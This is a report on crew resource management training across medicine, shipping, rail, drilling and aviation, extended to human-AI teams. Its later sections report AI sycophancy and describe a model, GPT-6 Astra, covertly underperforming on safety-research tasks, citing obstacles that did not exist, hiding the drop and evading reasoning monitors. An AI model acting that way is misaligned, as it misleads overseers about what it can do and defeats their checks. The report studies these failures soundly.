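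It may also be that neither programme did much and the surgical hospitals improved for other reasons. A randomised trial of surgical team training by Duclos and colleagues fits this explanation. According to *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a systematic review, deaths fell significantly in both groups of that trial, with no significant difference between them. The review attributes the lack of difference to flawed methods, including that staff and assessors knew who had been trained. That is a weak explanation, because assessors who expect training to work are more likely to exaggerate a benefit than to hide one. However, the trial's margin of error was too wide to rule out a large benefit.

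The same review describes a hospital study by Forse and colleagues in which the death rate fell from 2.7 to 1 percent within nine months of the training, then rose to 1.5 percent a year later. If the training caused the fall, this suggests that some of the benefit wears off without continued support. The study had no untrained group, so the changes could have other causes.

A long programme with coaching and compulsory briefings probably saves some surgical patients, though fewer than the 18 percent figure suggests. There is no good evidence that a short course on its own prevents deaths or injuries. The Veterans Health Administration could have provided a much clearer answer with little extra effort by training its hospitals in random order. Training them all took two years, so some had to wait anyway.

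### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have measured behaviour more often than results. *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies, only two of them randomised. Twelve compared the same department before and after training, a design that would have wrongly shown success in Marquardt and colleagues' ethics study. The reviewers rated the evidence for better teamwork as moderately certain and the evidence for benefits to patients as low or very low in certainty. In one study, resuscitations took about 16 percent less time after the training. None of the 15 studies reported on deaths or complications.

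Controlled studies have found changes in behaviour after CRM training. *Effectiveness of Simulation-Based Teaching Methods in Learning Obstetric Emergencies Among Healthcare Students*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Chan and colleagues in which all the students had lessons on severe bleeding after birth and some also had CRM-based simulation training. The students who had the simulation training scored higher than the others for communication, situation awareness and taking responsibility for their roles, but not for decision making.

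Other evaluations cannot support their researchers' conclusions. *Transformation of Teamwork and Leadership into Obstetric Safety Culture* (Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a decade of CRM courses at a Hong Kong hospital. In one phase, 69 doctors and nurses rated their own behaviour at the end of the course and again three months later, and their average total rose from 99.2 to 103.9. In another, 95 staff answered questions about handling conflict and about their confidence at the same two points. Their answers hardly changed, which the researchers take as proof that the course had a lasting effect. But nobody asked these questions before the course, so the answers would look the same if it had taught the staff nothing.

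Eismann, Halser and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design in *A randomised study on the comparative performance of German paramedics*. They trained 36 ambulance teams for a day to treat patients with breathing problems. After each simulated emergency, half the teams discussed their medical decisions and the other half discussed teamwork, using CRM principles. Six months later, 15 teams from each group returned for three more simulations, and two instructors who had not taught the course scored the videos.

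Each simulation lasted 600 seconds, and a team earned one point for every second left when it completed a required step, or no points if it never completed the step. Giving oxygen correctly after 100 seconds, for example, earned 500 points. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly. Since both groups had training, the result doesn't show whether either kind was better than no training.

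The videos suggest one reason the CRM group did no better. The course had taught a "10-for-10", a ten-second pause in which the team shares information and plans the next ten minutes. Only about one to three teams used it, and the groups did not differ significantly in their use of any CRM method the researchers counted. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether such a pause helps patients, but it suggests that one day of training is too little to make the pause a habit.

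*The surprising costs of on-site surgical team CRM training*, a Dutch analysis from 2025, points out that staff can't treat patients while they are training, so the cost includes the work they would otherwise have done. A hospital that pays for one day of training without follow-up may bear most of that cost and get little of the benefit.

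## Adapting the method to another industry or country

An airline's CRM course teaches skills that most hazardous work requires, but its examples are about cockpits and runways. Many airlines bought their first courses from other airlines or from training companies. Helmreich and colleagues report that even within the United States, these imported courses had less impact than courses written for the airline that used them. A drilling crew or a hospital ward differs from an airline much more than two airlines differ from each other, so a course for either needs more changes.

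### The steps of adaptation

The steps below combine advice from the Energy Institute's *Guidance on crew resource management (CRM) and non-technical skills training programmes* (2014) and the Rail Safety Regulators' Panel's *Guidelines for Rail Resource Management* (2007), written for Australian railways. The example is a gas plant at Longford, Australia, where an explosion in 1998 killed two workers and interrupted the state of Victoria's gas supply for two weeks.

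1. Study local accidents and ordinary work. At Longford a manager radioed the control panel operator to close valve TRC4, and the operator heard "FRC4". A designer who reads about this would watch some normal shifts to find out whether operators usually read valve numbers back.
2. Define the team. The manager and the operator were talking by radio, so the team includes people who can't see each other. It may also include contractors and the previous shift.
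3. Choose the skills. People who know the job list its activities and rate each one by how much it affects safety and how often it comes up. Giving instructions by radio would score high on both, so the course should teach closed-loop communication.
4. Write local scenarios. Trainees might practise a shutdown that involves two valves with similar names. The Energy Institute sees little point in discussing flight computers with a drilling crew.
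5. Secure support from managers and regulators. Managers have to release staff for the course and react well when someone challenges them afterwards. Some supervisors feel criticised by a course about leadership and error, and involving them in its design can help. Regulators can require the training or supply materials for it.

The third step can go wrong if the designer only multiplies the two ratings. Suppose radio instructions score 4 out of 5 for their effect on safety and 5 for frequency, giving a combined score of 20. Restarting the plant after a breakdown might score 5 and 1, giving only 5, so a short course would leave it out. But the Longford explosion happened during a restart, when hot oil flowed into equipment that had become too cold. It makes sense to reserve some of the course for rare, dangerous work, whatever its combined score.

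Many programmes skip the first step, a systematic analysis of what trainees need. Schuermann and Marquardt (2016), in *Adaptation of Crew Resource Management Training in High-Risk Industries*, interviewed ten CRM trainers and found that most did not do one. Seven of the ten worked in aviation, where the authorities' syllabus partly replaces this analysis. A fire service or a shipping company may have no equivalent syllabus, and the study included only one trainer from each of these fields.

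A CRM course also can't fix every problem found in an accident investigation. The Longford inquiry criticised the plant's management and technical training as well as the misunderstanding over the valve. Studies of aircraft maintenance indicate that CRM does not make up for a shortage of staff or equipment.

### Five industries compared

The entries in this table come mainly from the Energy Institute and the Rail Safety Regulators' Panel. The offshore row also uses *Crew Resource Management for Well Operations teams* (2014), by OGP, an international association of oil and gas producers. The hospital row uses *Implementation and Effectiveness of Crew Resource Management in the Medical Sector* (2020), by Kraft, Benning and colleagues.

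| Industry | Name of the programme | Who is trained | What changed from aviation | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | Bridge, engine room or maritime resource management | Navigation and engine crews, sometimes together | Bridge and engine room simulators, and often a separate module on emergencies | Yes, since amendments in 2010 to the international code on seafarers' training |
| Railways (Australia) | Rail resource management | Drivers, guards, signallers, controllers and track workers | Covers teams whose members work far apart and for different employers | No, under the 2007 guidelines |
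| Offshore oil and gas | Well operations CRM | Drillers, their supervisors and support staff | Examples from well control, and communication with the shore and the other shift | No, but industry bodies have recommended it since 2012 |
| Nuclear control rooms | CRM or team skills training | Control room operators and shift supervisors | Reactor simulators, with more time for decision making | Varies, and some companies assess the skills when they renew licences |
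| Hospitals (Germany and Switzerland) | CRM or simulation team training | Doctors and nurses, often together | A simulated medical emergency, usually with a dummy as the patient | No, though a few hospitals require it themselves |

The 2010 amendments make CRM mandatory in shipping, although Schuermann and Marquardt state that it is not mandatory outside aviation. In the United Kingdom, the required course is called "human element, leadership and management", so someone searching for CRM could easily miss it.

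The largest comparison of such programmes is *How Did Crew Resource Management Take-Off Outside of the Cockpit* (Havinga, de Boer and colleagues, 2017). It covers 42 papers published up to the end of 2015: 18 on shipping, ten on oil and gas, eight on nuclear power and six on air traffic control. Nearly all the programmes shared the same broad aims, with safety a goal in 41 papers and better performance in 34.

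The papers differed much more on how CRM achieves those aims. All 42 described expected changes in individuals, while only six mentioned changes in the team as a whole, such as a shared mental model. Ten linked CRM to following procedures more closely, nine described it as something other than procedures, and the other 23 did not address the question. These differences affect what a course should teach. If CRM works by improving compliance, an instructor should correct a crew that departs from the checklist, but if it works by improving judgement, the instructor might first ask the crew for their reasons.

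The content also varied. Of the 20 programmes whose modules Havinga and colleagues could list, 19 covered leadership and 19 covered cooperation, but only about half covered situation awareness. Stress and fatigue took up 28 percent of the average offshore course and 6 percent of the average maritime one. Neither of the two nuclear programmes had a module on stress and fatigue, which seems odd because nuclear staff work night shifts.

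### Offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, tested whether the Macondo well was sealed. They reduced the pressure in the well and watched whether it rose again, which would mean oil or gas was leaking in. The pressure in the drill pipe did rise, but the crew explained the reading away and relied on a second pipe that showed no flow. Later that evening, gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people.

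In *Everything was fine*, Roberts, Flin and Cleland (2015) used a model of drillers' situation awareness to examine why the Deepwater Horizon crew wrongly concluded that the well was stable. They had seen the warning but misread it, so assertiveness training alone would have helped little. According to OGP, drilling companies already offered some training in leadership and communication but had paid less attention to situation awareness and decision making.

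After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, a few researchers and companies tried CRM with platform crews, but it did not spread far. The response to Macondo, and to the 2009 blowout at the Montara well off Australia, was broader. A British advisory group called on companies to assess leadership and supervision in well crews, and in 2012 Norway's oil and gas association recommended that the industry consider CRM.

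OGP then commissioned a syllabus from psychologists at the University of Aberdeen. They found no published studies of CRM training for drilling crews, so they reviewed research on related work and interviewed 33 people about routine and difficult jobs. They marked 1,224 passages that described a non-technical skill and sorted them into six categories.

| Skill | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| Teamwork | 28% |
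| Situation awareness | 23% |
| Communication | 18% |
| Supervision and leadership | 12% |
| Decision making | 10% |
| Coping with stress and fatigue | 9% |

The psychologists concluded that drilling crews need the same skills that other industries train. The interviews are weak support for this because the six categories came from earlier research and did not include a place for skills specific to drilling. The sample also included only one driller and one assistant driller, the people who operate the drilling equipment, though some of the senior staff had done those jobs before. The researchers called the data preliminary and noted that studies designed to assess people's skills have interviewed about 25 people for each role.

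The resulting two-day course adapts CRM mainly by changing the examples and the idea of the team. Trainees discuss real well control incidents and practise spotting signs that a well is becoming unstable. They also discuss who "the team" is, since a decision on the rig may involve the oil company, a drilling contractor, several service companies and an office on shore. Junior crew members attend the leadership module too, partly because some of them will be promoted.

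The association, by then called IOGP, followed this with *Implementing WOCRM training*, a guide for trainers, and with a set of behavioural markers. IWCF, a well control training body, later released a free awareness course. In HSE Review's *IWCF launches training course to increase safety in oil and gas*, IWCF's chief executive says that blowouts have "continued at a high rate" since 2010. He was promoting the course and gave no figures, and his remark doesn't show whether the crews involved had taken any CRM training. Even so, publishing a syllabus does not make wells safer unless companies use it.

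### Railways, where the team may never meet

Australian rail regulators and companies began their project in 2005 after several serious accidents, including those at Glenbrook and Waterfall in New South Wales. Their first difficulty was deciding who belongs to a rail crew. A gang of track workers can talk face to face, but their safety also depends on a train driver, a signaller and a protection officer, who is responsible for keeping trains away from them. These people communicate by radio and signals, may never have met, and often have different employers.

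The Rail Safety Regulators' Panel recommends joint training for staff in different jobs, such as drivers and signallers. One of its reasons is an accident at Dryden, Canada, in 1989, when an airliner took off with snow and ice on its wings and crashed. The cabin crew had not passed on what they knew about the snow, partly because they assumed that the pilots already knew. Some airlines responded to accidents like this by training pilots and cabin crew together. A driver and a signaller could make the same mistake about each other, and a day in a classroom together would let each learn what the other can see.

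The preferred course lasts two or three consecutive days and has two instructors with different roles, such as a driver and a controller, so trainees can see the two roles cooperating. The instructors keep their normal jobs and each teaches about once every six to eight weeks, so they remain familiar with the work. The Panel also offers less demanding versions, because some companies are short of drivers and heritage railways rely on volunteers. A company can train each occupation separately or spread the modules over several months. The Panel considers both options worse than the full course but much better than nothing.

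Companies that want to try the training can first fill in a questionnaire about their safety culture. The Panel was particularly interested in whether they had a "just culture", in which people answer for deliberate violations but not for ordinary mistakes. Most of the companies it consulted had no formal just culture policy, and in some, people still expected blame after an error. A driver who admits in class to having nearly passed a red signal is unlikely to admit a mistake again if a manager hears about it and starts disciplinary proceedings. But the Panel did not want companies to wait for a perfect culture, since many airlines had introduced CRM successfully without a mature safety culture.

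The Energy Institute describes four problems that threatened the training at V/Line, an Australian passenger railway. The organisers had to win management's commitment and money, leave enough time for discussion, resist pressure to cut the course to one day, and stop disruptive participants from spoiling it for others. Three of these problems are about time and money rather than the content of the course.

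The Panel calls its model "best practice", but based it on experience in aviation and other industries. The model is therefore a well-informed plan for railways rather than a method that had already reduced railway accidents.

### What the evaluations found

Fifteen of the papers in Havinga and colleagues' review evaluated a programme. The reviewers accepted a result only if the researchers had made a comparison, used statistics to rule out chance, explained how they took their measurements, and analysed the attitudes or skills they meant to measure. Of the six results that passed, two were positive, one was mixed and three showed no effect.

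These six results came from only three studies:

- Nuclear operators' attitudes improved after a team skills course.
- In a Korean study, nuclear operators with CRM training worked together better in a simulator than those without it, but reported no difference in situation awareness or workload.
- Offshore workers' attitudes to decision making and personal limitations improved, but their attitudes to communication and situation awareness did not. They also showed no gain in knowledge.

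The positive results are doubtful because the trained group in the Korean study had more experience than the other group, and the people who rated them had designed and taught the course. The negative results are also doubtful, since the offshore study was small, its participants already had favourable attitudes, and they took the final knowledge test when they were about to go home. All the measurements came straight after training, so they don't show whether any benefit lasted.

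None of the eight maritime evaluations passed, although shipping is the only one of the four industries in which an international agreement now requires the training. One evaluation reported large improvements in a company's safety record between 1992, when its programme began, and 1996, but the company had introduced three other safety measures over the same period, and accidents were falling across the industry.

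Havinga and colleagues have another reason to doubt a clear link between CRM and safety. The largest change they found in any single attitude was 9 percent, or less than half a point on a five-point scale. They also found only weak evidence that such attitudes affect behaviour, although evaluators usually assume that a gain at one of Kirkpatrick's levels leads to a gain at the next. They argue that CRM either changes behaviour very little or works in another way, such as by making people feel safer speaking up. They want the designers of each programme to state how it is meant to improve safety and then measure whether it works that way. For instance, a railway that trains drivers and signallers together should test whether they understand each other's work better, which an attitude questionnaire would not reveal.

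The review left out hospitals because others had covered them. The later hospital research described in the previous section has not settled whether patients benefit. Kraft and colleagues interviewed 20 people who run CRM courses in German and Swiss medicine. Eighty-five percent had noticed better communication at work after the training and 30 percent thought patients did better, but none had measured patient outcomes. Trainers are also likely to notice the successes of their own courses.

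### Why courses travelled badly between countries

Helmreich and colleagues found that American courses did much worse abroad than at other American airlines. They explained the difference using three dimensions of national culture defined by the Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede.

- Power distance is how far people accept that leaders have authority over them. Where it is high, a first officer may see questioning the captain as disrespectful, so advice to be more assertive may have little effect.
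- Individualism is how far people put their own goals before those of the group. Americans score high, which may make some pilots less receptive to lessons on teamwork. Many countries with high power distance score low, so their pilots may accept those lessons readily while rejecting the ones on assertiveness.
- Uncertainty avoidance is the need for rules and clearly defined procedures. Where it is high, pilots may welcome CRM if it comes as a list of required actions. Helmreich and colleagues suspected that low uncertainty avoidance was one reason American pilots often left checklists unfinished.

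Culture also appeared to affect how pilots used automation. Pilots from countries high in power distance or uncertainty avoidance were more likely to use it without question, while pilots from countries low in either were more willing to disengage it. A course that tells busy crews to switch off the flight computer and fly by hand may therefore meet more resistance in some countries than in others. Neither tendency is always safer, because a pilot can also disengage a system that is working correctly.

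An airline can adapt the training to its pilots' culture instead of trying to change that culture. The Energy Institute suggests teaching people in strongly hierarchical cultures that company procedures give them a duty to speak up. If the manual requires the first officer to call "Speed" whenever the aircraft is 10 knots too fast, a first officer who makes the call is obeying the airline rather than disrespecting the captain. Malaysia's national airline and others made national culture part of their courses.

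### How much national culture explains

National culture probably explains less than this account suggests. Imported courses also did worse within the United States, where the pilots shared a nationality. An airline that buys a course from abroad gets unfamiliar procedures, examples from another company and perhaps instructors who speak a different language, any of which could make the course less effective. Helmreich and colleagues did not separate these causes from culture.

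National scores are also averages, and an instructor who assumes that everyone from a more deferential country is deferential will often be wrong. Suppose pilots in two countries rate their willingness to challenge a captain from 0 to 100, with averages of 50 and 60 and a standard deviation of 20 in each country. If the ratings follow a bell curve and we pick one pilot at random from each country, the pilot from the more deferential country will be the more willing one about 36 percent of the time. If the two groups are the same size, nationality accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the ratings.

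Some evidence from earlier sections also fits the theory badly. Fischer and Orasanu found that rank affected the wording of requests more among American pilots than among pilots from three European countries. At Tenerife, the captain whose prestige may have silenced his flight engineer was Dutch, and the Netherlands scores low on Hofstede's power distance scale. One accident can't disprove a claim about averages, but it shows that a steep authority gradient can arise in an egalitarian country.

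National culture probably still has some influence. Noort and colleagues' analysis of cockpit recordings found that junior crew members raised fewer hazards where people more readily accepted differences in power. It makes sense to treat a country's score as a reason to find out how crews at a particular airline behave. The first step of adaptation, studying local accidents and ordinary work, already does this.

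### Conditions that help or hinder transfer

Airlines had several advantages when they introduced CRM, and industries that lack them have found it harder to adopt. Nobody has tested these advantages separately, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement.

Stable roles let people use their training with colleagues they have never met, as airline pilots do. Offshore, even job titles vary between companies, so a course has to explain who does what before it can teach people to check each other. A team that always works together has less need of stable roles, because its members can learn one another's habits.

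Standard procedures give flight crews fixed limits, such as an approach speed, that a junior member can point to when challenging a senior one. An industry without such limits may need to agree on some before it trains people to challenge senior colleagues.

Simulators also help. Bridge and engine room courses spread as ship simulators became more widely available, and the German and Swiss trainers all use simulation. But cheaper exercises can teach coordination too, so organizations without a simulator can still train their teams.

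Protected reporting supplies the local incidents that a course needs and lets trainees discuss their own mistakes. The experience of airlines suggests that it can be imperfect at first, but it probably has to improve soon afterwards, because trainees will notice if the company punishes the first person who follows the course's advice.

Finally, a regulator can make sure the training happens. After a British airliner crashed near Kegworth in 1989 because its pilots had shut down the wrong engine, the UK Civil Aviation Authority decided that CRM was necessary, although there were few studies of its effectiveness. Where nobody requires the training, it has to fit around daily work. Fires interrupted sessions run by Schuermann and Marquardt's fire service trainer, and some seafarers gave up part of their holidays to attend training. In Kraft and colleagues' study, 85 percent of the medical trainers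 wanted CRM to be mandatory and 95 percent wanted someone else, such as health insurers or hospitals, to pay for it.

But a legal requirement can't make a course good. Pollitt and colleagues complain that many airlines now run CRM mainly to comply with the rules, and the maritime evaluations show that an industry can require training without good evidence that it works. As with the Veterans Health Administration's surgical training, introducing a new requirement in random order would show much more clearly whether it worked.

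## Working with an AI system as a member of the team

As CRM spread to ships, railways and hospitals, its examples and its idea of who belongs to the crew changed, but the members were still people. In 2018 Shively and colleagues at NASA proposed extending CRM to automation. By then, automated systems could suggest a course of action and monitor both the pilots and the aircraft, and the researchers thought crews would get more out of such a system by treating it as a teammate. They call the result a human-autonomy team, meaning people and one or more automated systems that depend on each other to complete a task.

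### What NASA proposed

The proposal starts with two-way communication. If a passenger falls ill, the pilot may have information about the hospitals near each airport that the automation lacks, and needs a way to pass it on. The automation should offer options in return, with its level of confidence in each. According to Shively and colleagues, automation in 2018 typically couldn't evaluate a pilot's suggestion, give reasons for its own, or compare options. Language models can now do all three in plain English, although a fluent explanation may not give the real reason for a suggestion.

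An automated teammate also needs a briefing. The flight plan is easy to pass on because it is already digital, but the captain's choice of alternate airport or worry about the weather is harder to convey. Shively and colleagues suggest a "briefing interface" where the crew could enter this information. It could also store each pilot's communication preferences in a profile that is carried over from one aircraft to the next.

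The pilots and the automation would then monitor each other. The automation would check whether the pilots were falling behind with their tasks, perhaps also using their heart rate and gaze. If a pilot collapsed, or left the planned route without a plausible explanation, the system might alert air traffic control or even take over the aircraft. Pilots would also need some sign that the automation was still working as intended. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a lack of alerts meant that all was well or that the automation had stopped checking.

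A team member assigned to monitor may still do so too late. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, describes a computer simulation of a delivery service in which five electric vehicles made 60 flights in a day and one had a failing battery. None of the monitoring arrangements was perfectly accurate. When the simulated team members were busy, they put off monitoring until it was too late to help. The simulation involved no real operators, but it supports the CRM practice of making monitoring an explicit duty.

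Shively and colleagues argue by analogy that because CRM helped human crews use everyone's abilities, it should also help crews use the abilities of automation. They report no trial. The analogy seems strongest for procedures that pass on information, such as readbacks. It is weaker for procedures that address people's feelings, such as a captain's invitation to object, because the researchers assume that automation is not afraid to speak up. They worry more about whether the pilot will listen, and ask what a machine could use in place of a touch on the shoulder.

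### A sample working agreement

In a human-autonomy team, working agreements are the equivalent of standard procedures. They set in advance which tasks the person does and which the machine does, and under which conditions. In NASA's example, the automation may follow a route on its own authority until it detects a possible hazard, when it must ask a person whether to continue.

An agreement has to specify how much authority the machine has in each situation. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment in which each participant monitored four automated agents, uses four levels of authority. At the manual level, the person decides alone. At the advice level, the agent makes a suggestion and the person decides. At the consent level, the agent prepares a decision for the person to confirm or change. At the veto level, the agent acts and the person can reverse the result.

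Here is an invented agreement between two pilots and an AI flight assistant.

| Situation | The AI system | The pilots | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cruise | Changes the speed by up to 10 knots to save fuel, and announces each change | Can reverse any change | Veto |
| Storm or closed runway ahead | Prepares a new route, with the fuel, the arrival time and anything it could not check | The captain approves or changes it before the system enters it | Consent |
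| Less than 45 minutes of fuel expected at landing | States the minutes left and suggests an airport, every two minutes until a pilot announces a decision | Decide where to land | Advice |
| Below 1,000 feet | Reads out height and speed, and suggests nothing | Fly and make all decisions | Manual |
| Missing or contradictory data | Reports the problem and stops making changes | The pilot flying answers "I have control" | Manual |
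| End of any task | Reports what it finished, what it left undone and what it assumed | Check at least one item against another source | Does not apply |

The fuel rule would have produced the calculation that nobody on Flight 173 made aloud. The rule resembles graded assertion without the last step, because the system repeats its message but never takes over. The 45-minute threshold limits interruptions. Shively and colleagues warn that proposing a new route at every shift in the wind would overwhelm the pilot.

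Agreements like this can fail where two rules overlap. If a storm closes the runway when the aircraft is already short of fuel, the system should prepare a route for approval under one row but only advise under another. The crew could agree beforehand to follow the rule that gives the system less authority. Neogi and colleagues describe a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that searches systematically for gaps, overlaps and mismatches of authority in such teams. A crew without specialists could do a rough version by checking what happens when each pair of rows applies at once, which for six rows means only 15 pairs.

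The closest thing to a tested working agreement is "playbook" control, in which an operator picks from a set of prepared behaviours and the automation fills in the details. According to the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), playbooks reduced workload in experiments, even in conditions they were not designed for. Nobody had yet combined them with AI based on deep learning, and their effect on the operator's situation awareness was unclear.

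The same report discusses whether the person or the system should change the level of authority when conditions change. The few studies on this have generally found that workload and performance are better when the person does it, but a person in trouble may be too busy. Shively and colleagues suggest a spoken command, a button or a dial. This also prevents the system from sensing that the pilot is overloaded and taking over a task without the pilot noticing.

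### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

More recent proposals focus on training the people. Pollitt and colleagues want CRM courses to teach crews to challenge and verify an AI system's output. They also discuss a 2025 paper by Takacs and others, who predict that AI will handle most monitoring and routine tasks in future cockpits while pilots deal with emergencies. Takacs and colleagues want an "AI-CRM" framework that treats the system as a full teammate.

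Such a framework would have to cover trust, communication between pilots and AI, workload, and how to avoid dependence on the system, while preserving the pilot's authority. This is more a list of topics than a course. An inherent difficulty is that pilots who leave routine monitoring to a machine will get less practice at the skill they need to challenge it.

### Drone crews with a synthetic pilot

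The best-known experiments on human-autonomy teams put a computer program in one seat of a simulated drone crew. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a crew of three that communicated by text chat. A navigator planned the route, a pilot flew the drone and a photographer took pictures of targets. For each target, the navigator had to send the details to the pilot, the pilot and photographer had to agree on a height and speed, and the photographer had to tell the others when the picture was good.

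The researchers tested 30 teams on five missions of up to 40 minutes. The pilot was the program in ten teams, a novice in another ten, and in the last ten an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and sharing information at the right moment. The other two members were always students. The program, a model of human thinking built from about 2,400 rules, understood only a limited range of English, so the students got instructions on how to word their messages.

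| Average | Program as pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates within the team | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Teams with the program did about as well overall as teams with a novice, and their team scores were not significantly different. But they took longer to get a good picture at each target, and their members gave each other fewer updates and repeated more requests. The program's own score also got worse over the missions, partly because it malfunctioned, while the novices improved. On four of its 50 missions, the program stopped responding to its teammates, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores.

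Of the CRM behaviours, the program most clearly lacked anticipation. A good pilot tells the photographer about a height restriction before the photographer asks. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), which summarises this experiment and two others, reports that the program could identify what information it needed but not what its teammates needed, or when. It had little understanding of their tasks, which also made it poor at adapting to unexpected events. The human members then became more passive too, and the team settled into a rigid pattern of communication. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, by McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), is the journal article on the same three kinds of team.

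The evidence about questions is less convincing. Cooke and colleagues note that members of the other teams asked each other fewer questions as they gained experience, while teams with the program did not, and take this as a sign that coordination in the teams with the program never matured. But those teams had little room to improve on this measure, because they started at 5.5 questions, fewer than the 7.4 that the novice teams had come down to by the end.

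A team's work depends on what people believe about a teammate as well as on the teammate's abilities. In an earlier experiment with 20 teams, the pilot was always a human participant, but in half the teams the other two members thought the pilot was a computer. Those members gave the pilot more suggestions, liked the pilot better and reported less workload. They also planned less, and their teams handled targets less efficiently. Since the pilots were all people, some of the problems in human-autonomy teams must come from how people behave towards a machine.

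*Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research relevant to ships controlled from shore, also reports that human-autonomy teams coordinate worse and adapt less well to surprises. It bases this finding on studies of remotely piloted aircraft, so it adds little independent support.

The synthetic pilot is now outdated. A current language model would have no trouble with the abbreviations and misspellings that confused it, but understanding a message is a different skill from offering information unprompted. The result for the expert pilots is more likely to remain relevant, because much of their advantage came from a script for when to ask and when to tell, which a designer could also give to an AI system.

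### Getting to know an AI teammate

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to prepare people to work with an AI teammate. Sixty people played a simulated surveillance game, each flying one aircraft while a rule-based agent flew another. One group read a six-page document on how the agent worked, a second practised with it for a round, and a third learned only how to give it commands. All then played four rounds of four minutes.

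The average scores were almost the same: 1,287 for readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the rest. The groups played differently, though. The agent's aircraft could survive more damage than the player's, so sending it to inspect dangerous targets made sense. Readers and those who had practised worked this out sooner, but the third group had begun to catch up by the later rounds.

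Each kind of preparation had a drawback. Many readers gave the agent all the dangerous work, which was safe but ruled out the highest scores. Eight of the 20 said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent act on its own, but they understood less about how it made decisions and reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and free experimentation, which is reasonable, but they did not test the combination.

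Seven participants neglected their own aircraft because they were micromanaging the agent, and some of them took heavy damage or failed the round. Captains can make the same mistake with a first officer. A working agreement that specifies which decisions the person should leave to the agent could help.

### When the machine gives way

Automation bias resembles a steep authority gradient, with the machine in the captain's place. Language models have added the opposite problem, which researchers call sycophancy. A model may give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user objects without giving a good reason, which in CRM terms is a failure to maintain a challenge.

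Training can teach a language model to defer to people, even though it has no career to protect. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too agreeable, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

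In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) measured the problem by asking three models questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputing the answers. The models changed their answers to match the objection in 58 percent of cases. In 44 percent of all cases they changed from wrong to right, and in 15 percent from right to wrong. The last figure understates the danger because the total includes cases where the model's first answer was already wrong.

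The models in that study date from 2024, so its figures are a poor guide to current systems. A team can test its own system by asking it 50 questions with known answers, objecting to each correct answer without giving a reason, and counting how many it abandons. The team should also object to the wrong answers and supply the missing fact, because a system that never changed its answers would pass the first test but be a bad colleague. Shively and colleagues quote a CRM maxim, "what is right, not who is right", that describes the right standard.

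Teams can also avoid the problem by asking questions that don't suggest an answer. If a pilot asks "We can make it to Portland, can't we?", a system that tends to agree with its users may say yes. The pilot could instead ask "How many minutes of fuel will we have left at Portland?" A working agreement could also require the system to name the new fact that changed its assessment before it withdraws a warning.

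Systems that learn from their users need particular care. Neogi and colleagues describe an automated copilot that used a pilot's positive or negative reactions to learn when to warn about position errors. The training was meant to reduce false alarms and used a scripted pilot. A real pilot who disliked interruptions could train such a system to withhold warnings, much as the intimidating captains Foushee described taught their first officers to keep quiet.

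### A teammate that quietly does less

CRM mostly assumes that crew members share a goal. Two pilots may disagree about how to land, but both want to land safely, since both are on board. CRM also assumes that someone who reports a task as done has honestly tried to do it, and closed-loop communication offers little protection if they have not.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a case where this assumption failed. Staff had noticed the company's GPT-6 Astra model giving up on solutions that worked and citing obstacles that did not exist. They gave it matched coding tasks, some presented as research on AI safety and others as research on making AI more capable. It completed about 16 percent of the graded items in the capability version and 10 percent in the safety version, and did not disclose that its work on the safety version was worse.

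The drop coincided with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the task. Some of the work involved tasks like teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right for the model to openly refuse many such tasks. A captain can respond to a first officer who refuses and explains why, but one who agrees and then does the job badly misleads the captain about what the crew can do.

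This behaviour is hard to detect from a single result. On difficult tasks, a result of 10 percent looks like a genuine failure, and OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the problem. The matched tasks revealed it because they showed what the model could do when the task was described differently. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap, so a team can't assume that a new version will behave like the one it knows. It makes more sense to treat an upgrade as a change of crew member and repeat the tests.

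A model that obeys its limits may still not make an honest effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models go beyond the target they are authorised to work on when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. Yet Astra is the model that held back on safety research. Reading its written reasoning would not fully solve this problem, because the model could evade OpenAI's reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly in tests that instructed it to, according to the company's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

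Human crews may be poorly prepared for false reports from a machine. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* describes a third experiment, in which an experimenter imitated the synthetic pilot for 20 crews over ten missions. The crews got better at coping when a display lost information, but worse at coping when the synthetic pilot misunderstood them or failed to anticipate something. Near the end of the last mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the synthetic pilot fly to a dangerous site while reporting a false location, and crews handled this badly. The attack came only once, during the busiest mission, so lack of practice and high workload may partly explain the result.

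### A false briefing that the models did not question

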